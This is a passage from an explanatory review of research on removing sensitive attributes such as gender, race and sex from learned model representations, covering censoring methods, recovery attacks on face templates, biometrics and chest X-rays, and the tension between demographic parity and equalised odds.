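| UTKFace, race | 90.4%, 90.2% | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.8%, 97.9% | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Places, type of scene | 91.4%, 90.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Medical records, age | 84.3%, 80.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
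| Yelp reviews, author | 57.8%, 56.8% | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| Tweets, author | 76.2%, 58.0% | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Photo pairs, same photograph | 77.3%, 52.0% | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | not tested |

Censoring seemed to remove almost half of the race classifier's advantage over guessing, which fell from 19.7 to 10.8 percentage points. The recovery step brought it back to 16.9. Converting a representation cannot add information about S, so the censored representation must already have contained the recovered information. For identity, the recovery step beat the attack on the uncensored model, which suggests that the original probe had also missed some information.

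Censoring greatly reduced task accuracy in the tweet and photo-pair models. Raising γ reduced it further on FaceScrub and the tweets while barely affecting the attack, and made the attack more accurate on UTKFace and Yelp. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the discriminator's term may have overwhelmed the rest of the objective.

"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes, but one of its results is an exception. A second method replaces the discriminator with a direct penalty on estimates of I(Z; S) and I(Z; X). On the photographs of places, it cut the attack's accuracy at inferring the type of scene to 2.3%, or 3.1% with the recovery step, and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. The same method failed on the photo pairs, where task accuracy fell to 30% and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

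Censoring the last layer does not protect the layers before it. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier, fine-tuning its earlier layers to identify people still worked better than training a model from scratch. Censoring the first layer with γ = 0.5 removed nearly all of that advantage and lowered the classifier's accuracy on gender by 1.7 points. But with γ = 1, the classifier predicted gender no better than guessing, so the method needs careful tuning.

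### Face templates and stricter attackers

A face recognition system stores a template, the network's representation of a face, for every enrolled person. Retraining the network would change every template, so everyone would have to enrol again. Öztürk and colleagues therefore developed TEMPER, which leaves the network unchanged and learns a linear map that shortens each template. They train the map to make a classifier of gender or ethnicity as uncertain as possible, because a classifier that is consistently wrong would still reveal the attribute if its answers were reversed.

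The training also keeps two templates of the same person about as similar as they were before. Without this condition, the map could make the classifier fail by giving everyone the same template. One setting of an earlier method nearly did this. It reduced the accuracy of gender predictions to about chance, but the average similarity was 0.995 out of 1 whether two images showed the same person or different people.

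Öztürk and colleagues confirmed that the training classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attribute has been removed. In one variant of TEMPER, that classifier never predicted gender with more than 51.8% accuracy, but a new classifier reached at least 62.2% on the same templates. They therefore evaluated every method using the most accurate of four kinds of attacker, all trained afterwards. The table shows how often a system still accepted a genuine match when it wrongly accepted one in a thousand impostor comparisons.

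| Accuracy of the best gender attacker | Genuine matches accepted, TEMPER | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 96.0% (no removal) | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| At most 70% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| At most 60% | 94.2% | 87.9% |
| At most 55% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| At most 52.5% | 82.4% | 76.7% |

Reducing the attacker's accuracy from 96% to 55% lowered the share of genuine matches the system accepted by 5.5 percentage points. The final, much smaller reduction to 52.5% lowered that share by almost 10 more points, so the system would reject about one genuine match in six, compared with one in 42 originally.

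Most of the removal came from shrinking the templates, which did not require gender labels. Keeping only the 22 directions in which the 512-number templates varied most reduced the attacker's accuracy from 96.0% to 58.4%. Training TEMPER to hide gender at the same size reduced it only a little further, to 52.2%. This fits the earlier experiment with the letter c, in which a probe found the unneeded letter less often in smaller representations.

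Attackers were more accurate when they had better training data. The standard attackers learned from one photo collection and attacked people in another. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on different people from the same collection as the targets, none of the ethnicity settings they tested stayed near chance, though one of the gender settings did. In one ethnicity setting, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, where guessing among the four groups would give 25%.

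TEMPER also does not protect people the attacker already knows. An attacker who has a labelled template of the same person can match the two templates and copy the label.

### Voices, typing and touch

Khan and colleagues applied four removal methods to their models that recognise people by behaviour. For voice, the best method used adversarial training to re-encode the finished representations. In ECAPA-TDNN, it cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the error rate for recognising speakers rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. In WavLM, gender accuracy fell from 94.8% to 57.0% and the speaker error rate rose from 4.64% to 4.84%.

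Typing and touch models revealed gender less often, but Khan and colleagues report that it was hard to remove from them. In one model, a method that deletes gender-related directions raised the error rate from 12% to 45%. The researchers conclude that the ease of removal depends less on how much a model reveals about gender than on how that information is arranged. A method can remove gender without harming recognition if gender occupies its own directions in the representation, but not if the directions that reveal gender also distinguish individuals.

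The explanation is plausible, but the contrast between voice and typing is too simple, because the difference seems to lie more between the networks than between the signals. Gender was easy to remove from BehaveFormer, one of the two typing and touch networks, when accuracy was compared with the larger gender's share instead of 50%. In every collection, at least one method brought accuracy for gender to within 1.5 points of that share, or below it, and raised the error rate by less than two points. For the other network, Type2Branch, no method brought accuracy that low without raising the error rate by at least seven points. Picking the best of four methods on small test sets makes removal look more successful than it is.

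Trying to remove an attribute can also make it easier to predict. On a dataset of eye movements from 96 people, gender could be predicted with 79.2% accuracy after applying a removal method called PASS, up from 56.9%.

### Attributes that remain among people with the same label

The chest-tube leak that He and colleagues found among patients with the same diagnosis was large. In their 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, a collapsed lung was present in 88% of those with a tube and 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of

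0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11) / 2 ≈ 0.885.

After LEACE, an attack on all the X-rays had an AUC of only 0.804. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.870 before erasure to 0.771 after it. The overall AUC did not show this because about four-fifths of the comparisons used to calculate it were between X-rays with different diagnoses, and LEACE had made those comparisons less informative.

LEACE also lowered the AUC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues then removed only the linear differences between X-rays with and without a tube within each diagnosis. The detector's AUC recovered to 0.865, and the attack within a diagnosis did no better than it had against LEACE, with an AUC of 0.767. LEACE had therefore made the detector less accurate without hiding any more of the information about tubes that the diagnosis doesn't reveal. Neither method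 stopped nonlinear attackers, and another proposed defence raised a neural-network attacker's AUC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited representations.

### Two kinds of invariance

Even if a method removed the attribute completely, whether the model became fairer would depend on what "completely" means. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions.

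- Overall invariance means that Z has the same distribution in every group. If the head uses only Z, its predictions also have the same distribution in every group. This fairness criterion is called demographic parity, and it implies, for example, that a lender rejects the same share of each group.
- Same-label invariance means that Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label. The model then detects the same share of true cases in each group and raises the same share of false alarms. This criterion is called equalised odds.

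The two conditions conflict when outcome rates differ. If a model flags a share t of the people who have the outcome and a share f of those who do not, in both groups, then it flags πt + (1 − π)f of a group with outcome rate π. The difference between groups with rates π₁ and π₀ is

(π₁ − π₀) × (t − f).

This is zero only if the outcome rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the model flags people regardless of their outcome, so it is useless.

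Under equalised odds, the same warning can mean different things for different groups. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another default, and a model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of everyone else in each group. It would flag 31% of the first group and 17% of the second. About 77% of the people flagged in the first group would default, compared with 47% in the second. Same-label invariance can also hide differences in severity. If one group's patients tend to reach hospital later and sicker, their representations must still have the same distribution as those of the other group's patients with the same label.

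Same-label invariance has the practical advantage that it still holds if a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in each patient. That change breaks overall invariance, because more of the group's representations are now typical of sick patients.

### The errors that demographic parity requires

A short proof shows how demographic parity limits accuracy. Suppose a model predicts the outcome for a share q of each group, while the true shares are π₁ and π₀. If every prediction in a group were correct, the predicted and true shares would be equal. Any difference between them therefore requires at least that many errors, so the error rates satisfy e₁ ≥ |q − π₁| and e₀ ≥ |q − π₀|. Adding these gives

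e₁ + e₀ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₀| ≥ |π₁ − π₀|.

When two groups have default rates of 30% and 10%, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20%. A lender who predicts default for 20% of each group must be wrong about at least 10% of each. A lender who predicts default for 30% of each group could be right about everyone in the high-default group, but would be wrong about at least 20% of the other group.

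The bound is a minimum, so it does not show how much accuracy a particular model would lose. In the earlier loan example, where only the group helps predict default, the most accurate yes-or-no rule is to predict that nobody defaults. That rule already treats the groups equally, and its error rates add up to 0.40. Demographic parity greatly reduces accuracy when the other inputs would allow much better predictions.

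### Tests on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues trained models with each kind of invariance on five tabular datasets and two tasks from the Stanford chest X-rays. They removed half of the positive cases from one group, usually the one with the lower outcome rate, to make the rates differ more between groups. They chose the removal method that hid the attribute best, although none hid it completely.

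On the Adult data, the models predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After the researchers removed half of the high-earning women, 6% of women and 31% of men in the training data earned that much. Overall invariance reduced the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners, from 0.40 to 0.04. But the model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the equalised-odds gap, which compares error rates for men and women with the same label, rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

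| Task and groups | AUC, ordinary | AUC, overall invariance | AUC, same-label invariance | Equalised-odds gap, ordinary | Gap, overall invariance | Gap, same-label invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex (Adult) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High-level occupation, by sex | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Violent crime in an area, by share of Black residents | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
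| Credit default, by sex | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs, by sex | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart, by sex | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Overall invariance widened the equalised-odds gap in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks. Same-label invariance narrowed it in every task except predicting violent crime, where one group was too small for a reliable estimate.

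The Adult result also depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose to balance missed cases against false alarms. At the more common cut-off of 0.5, overall invariance reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. This made the groups' error rates similar but did not make the model useful.

Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because their methods left much of the attribute in the representation. Their own results give some support for this. In the occupation task, mild pressure towards overall invariance left the equalised-odds gap about the same, and the strongest pressure raised it to 0.31. On the X-rays, where overall invariance seemed to help, probes could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64.

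### The case for removing the attribute anyway

Privacy does not depend on whether a model's errors are fair. Someone who steals a database of face templates can learn people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR treats as a special category of personal data, even if the system recognises every group equally well. The kind of invariance that did worse on fairness may also protect privacy better. Suppose the two groups of borrowers are the same size and a same-label invariant representation reveals that someone will default. That person has a 75% chance of belonging to the group with the 30% default rate. Overall invariance would prevent this inference. He and colleagues accept such inferences as unavoidable when sharing data that predicts the label, and try to prevent only inferences that go beyond them.

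Another argument for removal is that a model cannot use a shortcut based on information it does not have. Parikh and colleagues accept that demographic shortcuts are dangerous. Comparing error rates at one hospital may not reveal these shortcuts, since Yang and colleagues found that X-ray models fair in Boston were often less fair elsewhere. Removing the attribute is a precaution against relying on relationships that may change, though it can also remove signs of disease.

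Supporters of removal may also distrust the labels. The bound counts every disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error. Suppose 20% of each group reoffends, but biased policing makes the recorded rates 30% for one group and 10% for the other. A model that perfectly predicted actual reoffending would satisfy demographic parity, yet it would appear wrong about at least 10% of each group. But demographic parity does not always correct for biased labels. If the hospital algorithm trained on costs had selected equal shares of each group, many of the sicker Black patients would still have gone without extra care.

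Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only the demographic information needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction. They acknowledge that all their ordinarily trained models encoded more than accuracy required. In the model that detects fluid in the lungs, same-label invariance cut the best probe's AUC for sex from 0.98 to 0.60, while the model's own AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Stronger attackers might recover more, as they did from the face templates. But the ordinarily trained model had made sex far easier to read than its task required, contrary to premise 3.
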